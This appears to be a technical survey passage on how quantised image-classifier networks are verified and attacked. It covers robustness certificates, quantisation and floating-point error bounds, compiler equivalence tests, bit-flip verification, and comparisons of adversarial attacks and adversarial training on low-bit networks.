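If an ageing lamp makes every picture 5 grey levels darker, a person would hardly notice, and the network may well still give the right label. But each darker picture lies outside the radius-4 box around the original, so the original's certificate does not cover it.

Certifying more test images would still leave almost all possible inputs without a proof. The radius-4 boxes around all 10,000 MNIST test images contain at most about 10^752 of the roughly 10^1888 images that the format allows. Most of the rest are meaningless noise, but they also include digits that people will write in future. QA-IBP's 95.6% counts test images that each have a proof, but it predicts the rate for new digits only if they come from the same source as the test set.

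An engineer with a graphics processor and a few seconds per input could run the verifier on each input as it arrives. But if drift has pushed an image deep into the region of the wrong class, the verifier can certify the wrong label.

Some properties avoid the problem because they cover all possible inputs. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores and asked how much the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. Their solver considered every combination of the other features, so the bound holds for any future student those features can describe. The largest possible change was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the average error on test data stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 at every precision. This works because a few discrete features describe a student completely, but nobody can write a formula that covers every image of a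 stop sign.

A verifier can also model the shift itself, which is a middle option between checking a small box and checking all possible inputs. It considers only the images that a particular change can produce, such as all rotations of x by up to five degrees, instead of letting each pixel vary independently. This is easy for the ageing lamp on an integer network, because darkening an image by a whole number of levels from 0 to 20 gives only 21 images. Running the network on all of them proves whether the label holds for that range.

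Shifts with continuous settings take more work to verify. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) study images in which something covers part of the view. When the covering patch has one uniform colour, a binarised network's output changes only at certain values of that colour, so testing one colour from each range between those values is enough. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for this case.

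Rotation and blur fit the same pattern in principle. As the angle changes slowly, an 8-bit image stays the same until some pixel crosses a rounding threshold, so a range of angles produces a finite list of distinct images. Finding all the thresholds is difficult, and the list grows quickly if the image can rotate, blur and darken at once.

VNN-COMP 2026 included two benchmarks of this kind, neither described as quantised. One joins a digit classifier to a second network that has learned to shear images, and six tools settled all 72 of its instances. Those certificates cover the images the second network generates, which may not match real sheared digits exactly. The other benchmark certifies object recognition while a camera moves, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 instances. The movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

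## Proofs and tests that the deployed model matches the verified one

Verifiers can handle much larger networks in real arithmetic than in integer arithmetic, so a developer may have a proof about the original network but not about the quantised version that runs on the chip. What was proved about the original may not hold after quantisation. Even a proof about the quantised network applies only to a mathematical model of it, and the software or circuit on the device may compute something slightly different.

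### Carrying a proof over to the quantised network

Suppose that, for every input in some region, quantisation moves each class score by at most d. Let f_c and f_j be the original network's scores for the predicted class c and a rival class j, and let g_c and g_j be the quantised network's scores. The predicted class can lose at most d and the rival can gain at most d, so

g_c − g_j ≥ (f_c − d) − (f_j + d) = (f_c − f_j) − 2d

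If the original margin, f_c − f_j, exceeds 2d for every other class j and every input in the region, the quantised network also assigns the label c throughout the region.

With d = 0.3, the margin has to exceed 0.6. If the smallest margin in the region is 0.7, from scores of 2.7 and 2.0, the scores become 2.4 and 2.3 at worst, so the label stays the same. If the smallest margin is 0.5, from scores of 2.5 and 2.0, they could become 2.2 and 2.3, which would change the label. The label may not actually change, because errors that large may never occur in opposite directions on the same input. To settle it, the developer would need to find a smaller d or verify the quantised network directly, with an SMT solver or QA-IBP.

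Both the margin and d must hold for the whole region. Measuring the error on test inputs isn't enough, since the error may be larger on an untested input. A real-valued verifier can supply the margin, but d requires a method that analyses both networks.

### Bounding the quantisation error

The simplest way to bound the difference between two networks' outputs is to compute a range for each output and subtract one range from the other. This usually gives a loose bound. If both outputs can lie anywhere between 2 and 5, subtraction allows a difference of up to 3, even if the two networks never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input.

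Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, track the difference itself from layer to layer. If a layer has weights w and inputs x in the original network, and ŵ and x̂ in the quantised one, then

ŵx̂ − wx = ŵ(x̂ − x) + (ŵ − w)x

The term ŵ(x̂ − x) is the error carried forward from earlier layers, and (ŵ − w)x is the error from rounding this layer's weights. QEBVerif bounds both, adds the difference between the biases, and widens the result by half a rounding step in each direction. It then bounds the difference after the activation function. The original unit only replaces negative values with zero, while the quantised unit also has an upper limit, so the tool distinguishes 18 combinations of the two units' ranges.

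In Zhang and colleagues' small worked example, 4-bit quantisation changes a unit's weights from 1.2 and −0.2 to 1.25 and −0.25. The resulting difference before the activation function lies between −0.194 and 0.133. Rounding the unit's output accounts for 0.25 of this interval's 0.33 width, so rounding activations contributes more to the difference here than rounding weights. At the network's output, the error lies between −0.245 and 0.118.

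With a lopsided interval like this one, a margin smaller than 2d can be enough. If two classes both had this interval, the predicted class's score could fall by at most 0.245 and the rival's could rise by at most 0.118, so any margin above 0.363 would be enough, compared with 0.49 under the 2d rule. In general, when two classes have the same error interval, the margin must exceed the width of that interval.

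If these bounds are too loose to prove the requested error limit, QEBVerif switches to an exact method. It describes both networks with linear constraints, some of whose variables must be whole numbers, and a solver searches for an input whose error reaches the limit. The faster method also has a symbolic version, which writes each bound as an expression in the network's inputs so that terms common to both networks can cancel.

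For classifiers, however, Zhang and colleagues verify the error only in the predicted class's score. The transfer rule also requires an error bound for every other class's score, so a developer would have to repeat the check for each one.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) introduced a method based on zonotopes, which are sets of values written as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols. Each symbol can take any value from −1 to 1. If a = 5 + ε and b = 3 + ε, then a − b is exactly 2, because the shared symbol cancels. Plain intervals don't record that a and b share a symbol, so they allow any difference from 0 to 4.

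Zonotopes can represent the result of a weighted sum exactly, but rounding and clamping turn a straight line into a staircase with flat ends. Treating them separately adds two noise symbols per unit, each with its own approximation error. Debbas and colleagues instead enclose the whole staircase between two parallel lines, which adds one symbol.

Suppose a unit's weighted sum x lies between −4 and 6, well below the upper clamp. Their formula bounds the output within 1.42 of 0.63x + 1.11. Rounding first and then applying the standard zonotope rule for negative values would widen that margin to about 1.6. They proved that no narrower pair of parallel lines contains the staircase-shaped output. A slower version, the constrained zonotope, adds conditions such as "the output is never negative" and uses linear programming to tighten the final bounds.

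### Results on ACAS Xu

Both groups tested their methods on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Debbas and colleagues compared their methods with QEBVerif's symbolic version on ten of these networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table shows the average width of the error interval, so smaller numbers are better. A radius of 3 lets each normalised input change by about 0.012, and a radius of 26 by about 0.102.

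| Radius | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Constrained zonotopes give tighter bounds at radii 3 and 6, but the older symbolic method is tighter from radius 13 upwards. Most of the advantage at radius 6 comes from the 6-bit networks, where the bounds are 5.1 wide with constrained zonotopes and 34.3 wide with the symbolic method. For 10-bit networks at the same radius, the symbolic method is slightly better, with a width of 2.8 against 3.7. Plain zonotopes take about 2 milliseconds on average, and the symbolic method takes about half a second.

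At radius 19, the zonotope bounds change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although extra bits should reduce the quantisation error. The bounds at that radius are therefore a poor measure of quantisation error. Debbas and colleagues analyse the two networks separately and subtract the results, so approximation errors from both analyses build up. Sharing the input noise symbols between the networks hardly changed the average width of the bounds, which suggests that most of the excess width comes from the activation functions.

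Widths in the hundreds are useless for the transfer rule, because Zhang and colleagues set error limits of 0.05 to 0.4 for these networks, and even an interval from −0.4 to 0.4 is only 0.8 wide. The results also vary greatly between inputs and networks. Debbas and colleagues centred all their runs on a single input, where the symbolic method's average width at 8 bits and radius 6 was 7.6. In Zhang and colleagues' test, on one network and five inputs, it was 0.16 for the predicted class.

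In that test, the symbolic method proved 24 of 25 error limits at 8 bits and radius 3, but only eight at radius 13 and five at radius 26. It also proved fewer limits for larger networks. For 8-bit digit classifiers at radius 3, it proved 136 of 150 limits for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 27 of 150 for one with four layers of 1,024. These counts exclude the exact method, which could prove more. Still, a real-valued verifier that can handle large networks is of limited use if nobody can find a small enough d for them.

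### Floating-point results depend on order and precision

A proof can also fail to apply because the device does arithmetic differently from the verifier's model. In exact arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1. A single-precision number has 24 significant bits, one too few to store 2^24 + 1 (16,777,217), so the computer rounds it down to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2^24 leaves 0. Double precision has 53 significant bits and gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the subtraction comes first.

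Each unit in a neural network adds up many products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and sometimes how many inputs the network handles at once. A graphics processor may split a sum into parts, add them in parallel and combine the subtotals. The same weights and input can therefore produce slightly different scores on two machines.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes between theoretical and practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, while a practically sound one bounds every output the deployed program can produce. The paper proves that common methods, including interval and zonotope analysis, can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. These methods account for their own rounding errors, but they follow one order of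 addition, and the device may use a different order whose result falls outside the computed interval.

To test this, the researchers built digit classifiers that work normally under some arithmetic settings and fail under others. One had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. They ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 MNIST test images. Every configuration missed the failures in a precision-sensitive network and in the hardest order-sensitive network, but detected them in the easiest order-sensitive network. However, the hardest order-sensitive network did not fail in any of the eight software and hardware settings they tried.

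These networks were deliberately constructed, so the experiment shows that the proofs don't cover deployed arithmetic, but not how often ordinary networks fail. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also tested ordinary networks, using a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose code has been formally verified. On three normally trained image classifiers, false certificates existed only at tiny radii, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a search found no test image with a false certificate.

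Murray got a different result after altering the weights to magnify rounding errors. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On an altered CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher because the search could miss cases. A developer who trained the network has much less reason to worry about this than one who downloaded the weights from a stranger.

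### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's remedy is to add a rounding allowance to a Lipschitz certificate. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If the margin at x is greater than Lε, it stays positive for every input within a distance ε, measured in L2 norm. Rounding breaks this argument because it can move a score by a fixed amount even between two almost identical inputs. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and requires

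measured margin − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x and E₂ bounds it everywhere within the distance ε. The argument passes from the measured score to exact arithmetic at x, moves to a nearby input, and passes back to floating point there. It needs an allowance for each crossing, much as the transfer rule allows for an error in each of two scores.

The allowance holds for any order of addition. For a sum of n products, the main part of the rounding error is at most

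(1 + u)^n − 1

times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻¹¹ in half precision, a 16-bit format. With 784 inputs, this comes to about 0.005% in single precision and 47% in half precision. The errors also pass through every later layer, and the method certifies nothing in half precision.

In single precision, the share of MNIST test images with a certificate fell from 95.74% to 95.50%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. The allowance grows with the size of the numbers entering the network, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the changes that the certificate covers. Running the network in double precision before deployment and measuring its internal values gives tighter bounds, which raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. Each certificate takes a few milliseconds on a laptop.

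The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the usual radii on the altered networks. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The method applies to fully connected networks whose activation functions add no rounding error. These functions include the common one that replaces negative values with zero, but not smooth curves such as the sigmoid.

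### When integer deployment is easier to verify

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding error has a known bound, which allows practically sound verification. Fixed-point numbers are integers with an agreed scale, like those used in quantised layers on microcontrollers and FPGAs.

Integer addition gives the same total in any order unless the total becomes too large to store. In Jacob and colleagues' 8-bit layer, each product has a magnitude of at most 255 × 255 = 65,025. A signed 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of about 33,000 such products before the bias is added, far more than most small networks add in one unit. The chip rounds only after completing the sum, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result, and the verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly.

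A narrower accumulator can make the sum depend on the order of addition again. If an 8-bit accumulator stops at 127, then 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. The verifier also has to use the chip's rounding rule, rescaling and clamping. Some quantised networks store their weights as integers but convert them to floating point before computing, so they save memory but still have the problems of floating-point sums.

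Szász and colleagues note that, even with floating-point arithmetic, bound propagation is practically sound on a deterministic device if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the device. A microcontroller that runs one fixed program on one core may meet this condition if the developer knows the order that the compiler chose.

Integer deployment makes it easier to specify exactly which function the device computes, but proving properties of that function may be slower. The exact specification is probably worth the extra solving time for a small network with wide accumulators, but for a large network, a floating-point certificate with an allowance for rounding error may be the only proof a developer can get.

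### Comparing the two models on samples

Developers often skip the proof and instead check whether the original and compiled models give the same labels on the same inputs. Two models that disagree on 1% of inputs would still agree on all of 100 random inputs about 37% of the time.

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns such tests into a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a source of random inputs and the highest acceptable disagreement rate, such as one in 1,000. The program draws inputs one at a time, runs both models on each and updates a confidence interval for the rate. It accepts the compiled model once the whole interval lies at or below the limit, and rejects it once the whole interval lies above the limit plus a chosen gap. If neither happens within a fixed number of draws, the result is inconclusive. The confidence interval allows for repeated checking, because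 stopping as soon as an ordinary interval looked favourable would produce too many wrong verdicts.

Li and colleagues tested two compilers, TorchInductor and TensorRT, on graphics processors. They added random noise to 20 images for each of 21 classification tasks and set the limit at one disagreement in 1,000. The program accepted 817 of the 840 combinations of image and compiler, rejected four and reached no conclusion on 19. The median test took 13,312 draws.

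The program only needs the two models' labels, so it should also work with a microcontroller, although Li and colleagues didn't try this. At the speeds that Fanariotis and colleagues measured without an accelerator, 13,312 runs would take about 43 seconds for the small digit classifier and 71 minutes for MobileNetV2. Both times are practical before deployment, but a developer would have to repeat the runs for each neighbourhood of interest.

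Two real compiler faults show why the choice of neighbourhoods matters. One fault used the wrong method to interpolate between pixels and changed 52 of 10,000 test predictions. Li and colleagues checked noisy copies of 30 images, and for every image the program rejected the faulty version and accepted the repaired one. The other fault changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions but affected some images far more than others. The program rejected that version for 21 images, reached no conclusion on six and accepted it for three, because the fault had little or no effect near those three.

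Smaller errors can pass both kinds of test. When the researchers changed one layer's weights by 2%, all 1,000 ordinary test predictions stayed the same, and the program accepted the altered model for 26 of 30 images. A 20% change altered only one ordinary prediction, but the program rejected that model for 16 of the 30 images.

An accepted model can still disagree with the verified one. If acceptance limits the disagreement rate to one in 1,000, the model could disagree on one random input in 2,000, and an attacker could search for those inputs. The limit also applies only to the chosen kind of noise, and even full agreement wouldn't show that either model is right.

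### Hardware equivalence tests

Circuit engineers make similar comparisons. *Real-time Anomaly Detection for Liquid Argon Time Projection Chambers* (Chung, Cleeve and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed network for particle detectors in which charged particles leave trails in liquid argon. The network gives each part of the resulting image an anomaly score. The researchers translated the network into hardware code with hls4ml and compared its scores with those from the Python version. On every tested input, the two scores were identical or differed by 1.

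If the two versions' scores never differed by more than 1, they could disagree about an alarm only when the score was within 1 of the threshold. For example, if the detector raises an alarm at 20, a change from 20 to 19 prevents the alarm. But the test covers a finite sample, so it doesn't prove that the scores never differ by more than 1.

The comparison was also a simulation, not a measurement on a running chip. The tested network was the largest of three, and Chung and colleagues left it out of their hardware estimates because of its size. The middle one would need 218% of the target FPGA's multiplier blocks. The smallest is within the chip's total resources but too large for one of its four regions, where it would ideally fit. The network that eventually runs on the chip may therefore differ from the tested one, in which case it would need its own test.

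Ordinary test data can miss faults that appear only with unusual inputs. Suppose the software model clamps 260 to 255, but the circuit keeps only the lowest eight bits and stores 4. The two versions give the same results until an activation exceeds 255, which might never happen in the test data. A very bright image or a noisy sensor could make their scores very different. Engineers can add extreme inputs to the tests and check small components exhaustively, such as all 256 entries of an 8-bit activation table. A whole network has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

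### Errors in the stored weights

These proofs and tests assume that the weights in memory stay intact. In an 8-bit network, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 85 into −43, and researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes cause such flips in memory chips without direct access to the stored weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which checks whether a flip could change the label anywhere in a given input region. It replaces a vulnerable weight with a range that covers its possible altered values, propagates bounds through the network and uses an exact solver if the bounds are inconclusive. This was up to 30 times faster than checking every possible flip separately, and it proved most of the tested networks safe in the regions examined. By default, the proof allows for changes to only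 one weight or bias, so it doesn't cover widespread memory damage. It also assumes that the network converts its integer weights back to floating point before computing, so differences in the order and precision of the device's arithmetic could still affect the result.

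## Attack experiments on quantised classifiers

Verifiers can certify only fairly small quantised networks, so most of what researchers know about larger ones comes from attacking them. In a typical experiment, an attack alters each test image, usually within a fixed limit, and the researchers count how many images the classifier still labels correctly. This accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images.

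In several early experiments, low-bit networks kept more accuracy under attack than their FP32 originals. Rounding may have removed some adversarial examples, or the attacks may have failed to find examples that still existed.

### The case that quantisation protects

Rounding a network's activations removes any change too small to move an activation to another level, so it could keep an attacker's changes from reaching the output.

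Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, add a geometric argument. Coarse weights cannot draw finely shaped borders between classes, so each class occupies larger regions and a typical input lies further from the nearest border. For a network with q bits per weight and n input values, they estimate the average distance to a border as

1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2))

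Removing one bit from the weights doubles this distance.

The experiments used small MNIST networks with 1 to 10 bits per weight and an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. When the attack could change each pixel by more than 0.01 of the full range, or about 2.5 grey levels, networks with fewer bits kept more accuracy. For smaller changes, extra bits improved accuracy because more precise weights can separate similar digits.

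The formula matches the direction of the results above 0.01, but not their size. For 784 pixels and 1-bit weights, it gives an average distance of about 0.000016, whereas changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the image 0.28. The experiment also used a weak attack and left the activations unrounded. Gorsline and colleagues mention other early results suggesting that quantisation protects against attacks, including one by Galloway and colleagues on networks with 1-bit weights and activations.

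Rounding at the input cannot explain much protection against attacks. The usual limit for attacks on colour images is 8/255 of the full range, or eight levels of an 8-bit image, so an attack can change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. If the network takes the image's 8-bit levels directly as its input integers, all 17 values reach the first layer as different numbers. Rounding to those levels removes only changes smaller than half a level.

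Rounding can therefore absorb the perturbation only in later layers, where it can also help the attacker. A small change may push an activation just past a threshold, and rounding then enlarges that change to a full step.

### Zero and undefined gradients

The strongest attacks usually use gradients to find pixel changes that increase the error. This works well on an FP32 network, whose output changes fairly smoothly with its input.

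Rounding hinders an attack for the same reason it hinders training. The gradient is zero on each flat step, so the attack has no direction to follow, and undefined at each jump between steps.

An attack that sees only the network's scores can estimate a gradient by moving an input slightly up and down and comparing the results. For a function f that rounds to steps of 0.02, and a move of 0.001 each way, the estimate is

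[ f(x + 0.001) − f(x − 0.001) ] / 0.002

At x = 0.743, both values round to 0.74 and the estimate is 0. At x = 0.7495, one value rounds up to 0.76 and the other rounds down to 0.74, so the estimate is 10. Without rounding, both estimates would be 1. About nine in ten estimates are zero, and the rest are ten times too large.

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises when adversarial examples exist but the attack cannot obtain gradients that lead to them. An attacker can avoid the problem by using the straight-through estimator, as quantisation-aware training does, or by making adversarial examples on a smoother network and trying them on the quantised one. The second approach is a transfer attack.

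### Stronger attacks on low-bit networks

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) compared five attacks on networks trained with 1 to 4 bits. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for networks with quantised weights and activations. Two of the attacks, ZOO and SPSA, estimate gradients from scores. ZOO changes one input value at a time, while SPSA changes all of them together.

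| Attack | FP32 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| One gradient step | 12% | 66% | 19% | 18% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

The 2-bit network keeps 83% of its labels correct under ZOO but 0% under SPSA, although both attacks use only the network's scores. Testing with ZOO alone would therefore make the network look almost immune. The 1-bit network resists simple gradient attacks but keeps only 11% of its labels correct under Carlini–Wagner, a stronger attack that searches for the smallest successful change to the input and here uses the straight-through estimator.

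ZOO reduced the accuracy of every network with quantised weights and ordinary activations to 0%, even with 1-bit weights. This helps to locate the cause, because the output remains a smooth function of the image when only the weights are rounded but becomes a step function when the activations are rounded. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that quantised activations mask the gradient and that quantisation gives no reliable protection.

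Their results also count against the geometric argument. The successful Carlini–Wagner changes had an average L2 distance of 0.60 for both the 4-bit and 2-bit networks, and 0.58 for FP32. If each bit removed doubled the distance to the border, the 2-bit network would have needed changes four times as large as the 4-bit one. The 1-bit network needed somewhat larger changes, averaging 0.78, and kept slightly more accuracy under the two strongest attacks. Part of that may be real protection, but the network had also lost ten points of accuracy on unattacked inputs.

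### One INT8 network under different attacks

Microcontrollers mostly run INT8 networks, often quantised after training. Costa and Pinto (2024) tested such networks with ten attacks in *David and Goliath*. Two of their three tasks, CIFAR-10 and person detection, come from the MLPerf Tiny benchmark, and the third is recognising coffee plant diseases.

The attacks were tuned to bring each FP32 network's accuracy below that of random guessing, then run on the quantised versions with the same settings. This favours the quantised networks, because an attacker who wanted to fool an INT8 network would tune the attack on that network.

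One of their attacks, Square-L∞, adds coloured squares at random and keeps those that make the scores worse. Run directly on the CIFAR-10 networks, it left FP32 accuracy at 6.1% and INT8 accuracy at 82.3%. The altered images that had fooled the FP32 network brought the same INT8 network down to 29.9%, with changes of about the same size, so the direct attack had missed most of the INT8 network's adversarial examples.

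ZOO failed even more completely against the INT8 network. It did not change the images, so accuracy stayed at 87.5%, but images it had altered to attack the FP32 network reduced the INT8 network's accuracy to 39.6%. Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients by slightly increasing and decreasing the inputs. On average, 88% of the estimated gradient values were zero for INT8, compared with 70% for FP32.

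The INT8 network was 78.4% accurate on DeepFool examples made on the FP32 network, but only 9.8% accurate on those from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. DeepFool probably transfers poorly because it looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary and stops just beyond it. Quantisation shifts the boundary slightly, which can put the image back on the correct side.

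The AutoAttack result also shows how little the input rounding helps. Its changes averaged less than one grey level per colour value.

Costa and Pinto accept that some of the protection comes from gradient masking, but argue that quantisation also moves inputs further from the borders. Part of their evidence is the Boundary attack, which uses only the final labels. It fooled both CIFAR-10 networks on most images but made much larger changes to fool INT8, with an average L2 distance of 1.38 against 0.19 for FP32. However, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack run on FP32 produced examples with an average distance of 0.26, and these reduced the INT8 network's accuracy to 5.6%. For most images, the INT8 border was therefore much closer than the Boundary attack suggested. It may still be a little further away than the FP32 border, but these experiments don't establish by how much.

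The studies' findings also conflict on which attacks quantisation weakens. Costa and Pinto found that it dampens small changes to the input and amplifies large ones, while Gorsline and colleagues found that using fewer bits helped only against larger changes. The networks tested were very different, and only Costa and Pinto rounded the activations, so it is not safe to assume that a new classifier will follow either pattern.

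### A transfer attack without the original network

The transfer attacks above assume that the attacker has the FP32 original. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who has only the device. The attacker sends it 50,000 images, records its labels, and trains a separate floating-point network to imitate them. The attacker then makes adversarial examples on this network and sends them to the device. The attack requires access to the device's sensor input and a supply of suitable images. The researchers estimate that collecting the labels would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller.

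The imitation models gave the same label as the CIFAR-10 network on about 83% of images, which was enough for many adversarial examples to transfer. With changes of up to 8/255, the attack cut INT8 accuracy on 1,000 test images from 85.3% to 38.0%.

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. Their main evidence is that it does better than the score-based attacks in Costa and Pinto's study on INT8, but worse than they do on FP32. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results, with the last row from Huckelberry and colleagues and the others from Costa and Pinto. "Largest change" is the biggest change to any one colour value in an image, as a fraction of the full range, averaged over images.

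| Attack | Largest change | FP32 accuracy | INT8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-L∞, run on each network | 0.01 | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Square-L∞, examples from FP32 | 0.01 | 6.1% | 29.9% |
| AutoAttack, examples from FP32 | under 0.005 | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Boundary, run on each network | 0.01 on FP32, 0.08 on INT8 | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| Repeated gradient steps, examples from the imitation | 0.03 | 40.2% | 38.0% |

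The last row isn't evidence of a hardware-specific weakness. The same attack left the FP32 network at 40.2%, only 2.2 points above INT8, and with 1,000 images, sampling error alone is about three points either way for each figure. Huckelberry and colleagues also write that the examples transfer equally well to both networks. Square-L∞ does perform differently on INT8 and FP32, but Costa and Pinto's transfer test shows that it fails on INT8 largely because of masking.

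The table doesn't show which attack is stronger either, because the two studies trained their networks separately and the imitation attack could change each colour value by about three times as much as Square-L∞ could. The attackers also had different information, since Square-L∞ needs scores and the imitation attack needs only labels. The imitation-attack study gives firmer evidence that an attacker can halve an INT8 classifier's accuracy without access to its weights, scores or FP32 original.

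The attack was much less effective on person detection. INT8 accuracy fell from 86.1% to 75.7% with repeated gradient steps and to 73.4% with a single step. FP32 accuracy fell from 86.5% to 74.4% with repeated steps and to 75.5% with a single step. Repeated steps lowered accuracy slightly more for FP32 than for INT8, while the single step did the reverse.

Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a classifier with only two classes has a simpler decision boundary, which is harder to cross. Costa and Pinto's results make this unlikely to be the main reason, because AutoAttack examples from the FP32 original reduced their INT8 person detector's accuracy to 2.2%. The imitations may instead have been too poor, since they labelled only 70% to 72% of test images correctly, compared with about 86% for the network they imitated.

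### Adversarial patches

An attacker who can't edit an image digitally may be able to put a printed pattern in front of the camera. An adversarial patch simulates this by changing a small area of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel there can change. Such a patch can alter a pixel by a hundred levels or more, so rounding by half a level hardly affects it. These changes are also far larger than the small per-pixel changes that most certificates cover.

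In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks in Quantized Neural Networks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) made adversarial patches on 32-bit networks and applied them to networks with fewer bits, mostly trained with QAT. The CIFAR-10 patches were 6 by 6 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. The table shows how often the patches succeeded.

| Network and data | 32 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
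|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87% | 81% | 77% | 74% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 86% | 80% | 76% | 73% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 98% | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 100% | 66% | 61% | 55% |

On CIFAR-10, cutting the classifier's precision from 32 bits to 2 lowered the patch attack's success rate by only 13 points. Moving the ResNet-56 patch by 18 pixels in each direction or rotating it by 30 degrees lowered the rate by about another three points. Patches made on one kind of network also worked on others, with success rates of at least 70% even at 2 bits.

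The drop was much larger on ImageNet, a collection of bigger and more varied photographs. A second type of patch also lost much of its effect on some CIFAR-10 networks. Against VGG-16, its success rate fell from 96% at 32 bits to 42% at 8 bits with dynamic quantisation. Some of these losses may come from transferring the patches without adjusting them to the quantised networks. The low-bit figures are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for what patches can do. Even a patch that works half the time would be a serious problem for a camera that reads road signs.

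### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. It adds nothing to the network's size or running time, so it is attractive for small devices. By contrast, one defence in Costa and Pinto's study puts a second neural network in front of the classifier to clean each image. That network was so demanding that they could test it only on the small CIFAR-10 images.

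In *ODG-Q*, Tao and Wong (2022) combined adversarial training with QAT on a 4-bit ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. Every attack could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. In the table, the attack with full access uses the network's own gradients, which the black-box attack cannot access.

| Training | No attack | Full access | Black-box | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QAT | 87.5% | 9.1% | 22.8% | 41 min |
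| Adversarial, 5 attack steps per batch | 72.1% | 54.5% | 44.0% | 365 min |
| Adversarial, 7 attack steps per batch | 65.5% | 62.0% | 43.7% | 445 min |
| ODG-Q | 84.9% | 81.0% | 49.4% | 41 min |

Five-step adversarial training raised accuracy under the full-access attack by 45 points, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 15 points and made training take nine times as long. ODG-Q, a faster method by Tao and Wong, reuses changes from earlier batches instead of computing several new steps each time. It appears to give far more protection and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by only 2.6 points.

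The black-box column casts doubt on this. An attacker with full access can do anything that an attacker with less access can, so full access should never leave the network with higher accuracy. Yet ODG-Q's accuracy is more than 30 points higher under full access, which suggests that the method hides the gradient. The two adversarially trained networks show the same reversal on a smaller scale.

The two columns may not be comparable. Tao and Wong also report accuracy under random noise, which requires no access to the network, and for ordinary QAT it is 72.9% in one setting and 56.1% in the other. If the limits on the changes were the same, the lower figure in each row is the better estimate, and five-step training raises accuracy under attack from 9.1% to at most 44.0%. ODG-Q, at 49.4% or less, would still be slightly better and require much less computation.

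*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) compares adversarial training followed by post-training quantisation with adversarial training during quantisation-aware training. The attack takes 20 gradient steps and changes each colour value by up to 0.03.

| Version | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
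|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 79.3% | 3.2% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| QAT | 74.9% | 52.6% | 71.8% | 68.6% |
| PTQ | 71.8% | 8.3% | 65.3% | 62.9% |

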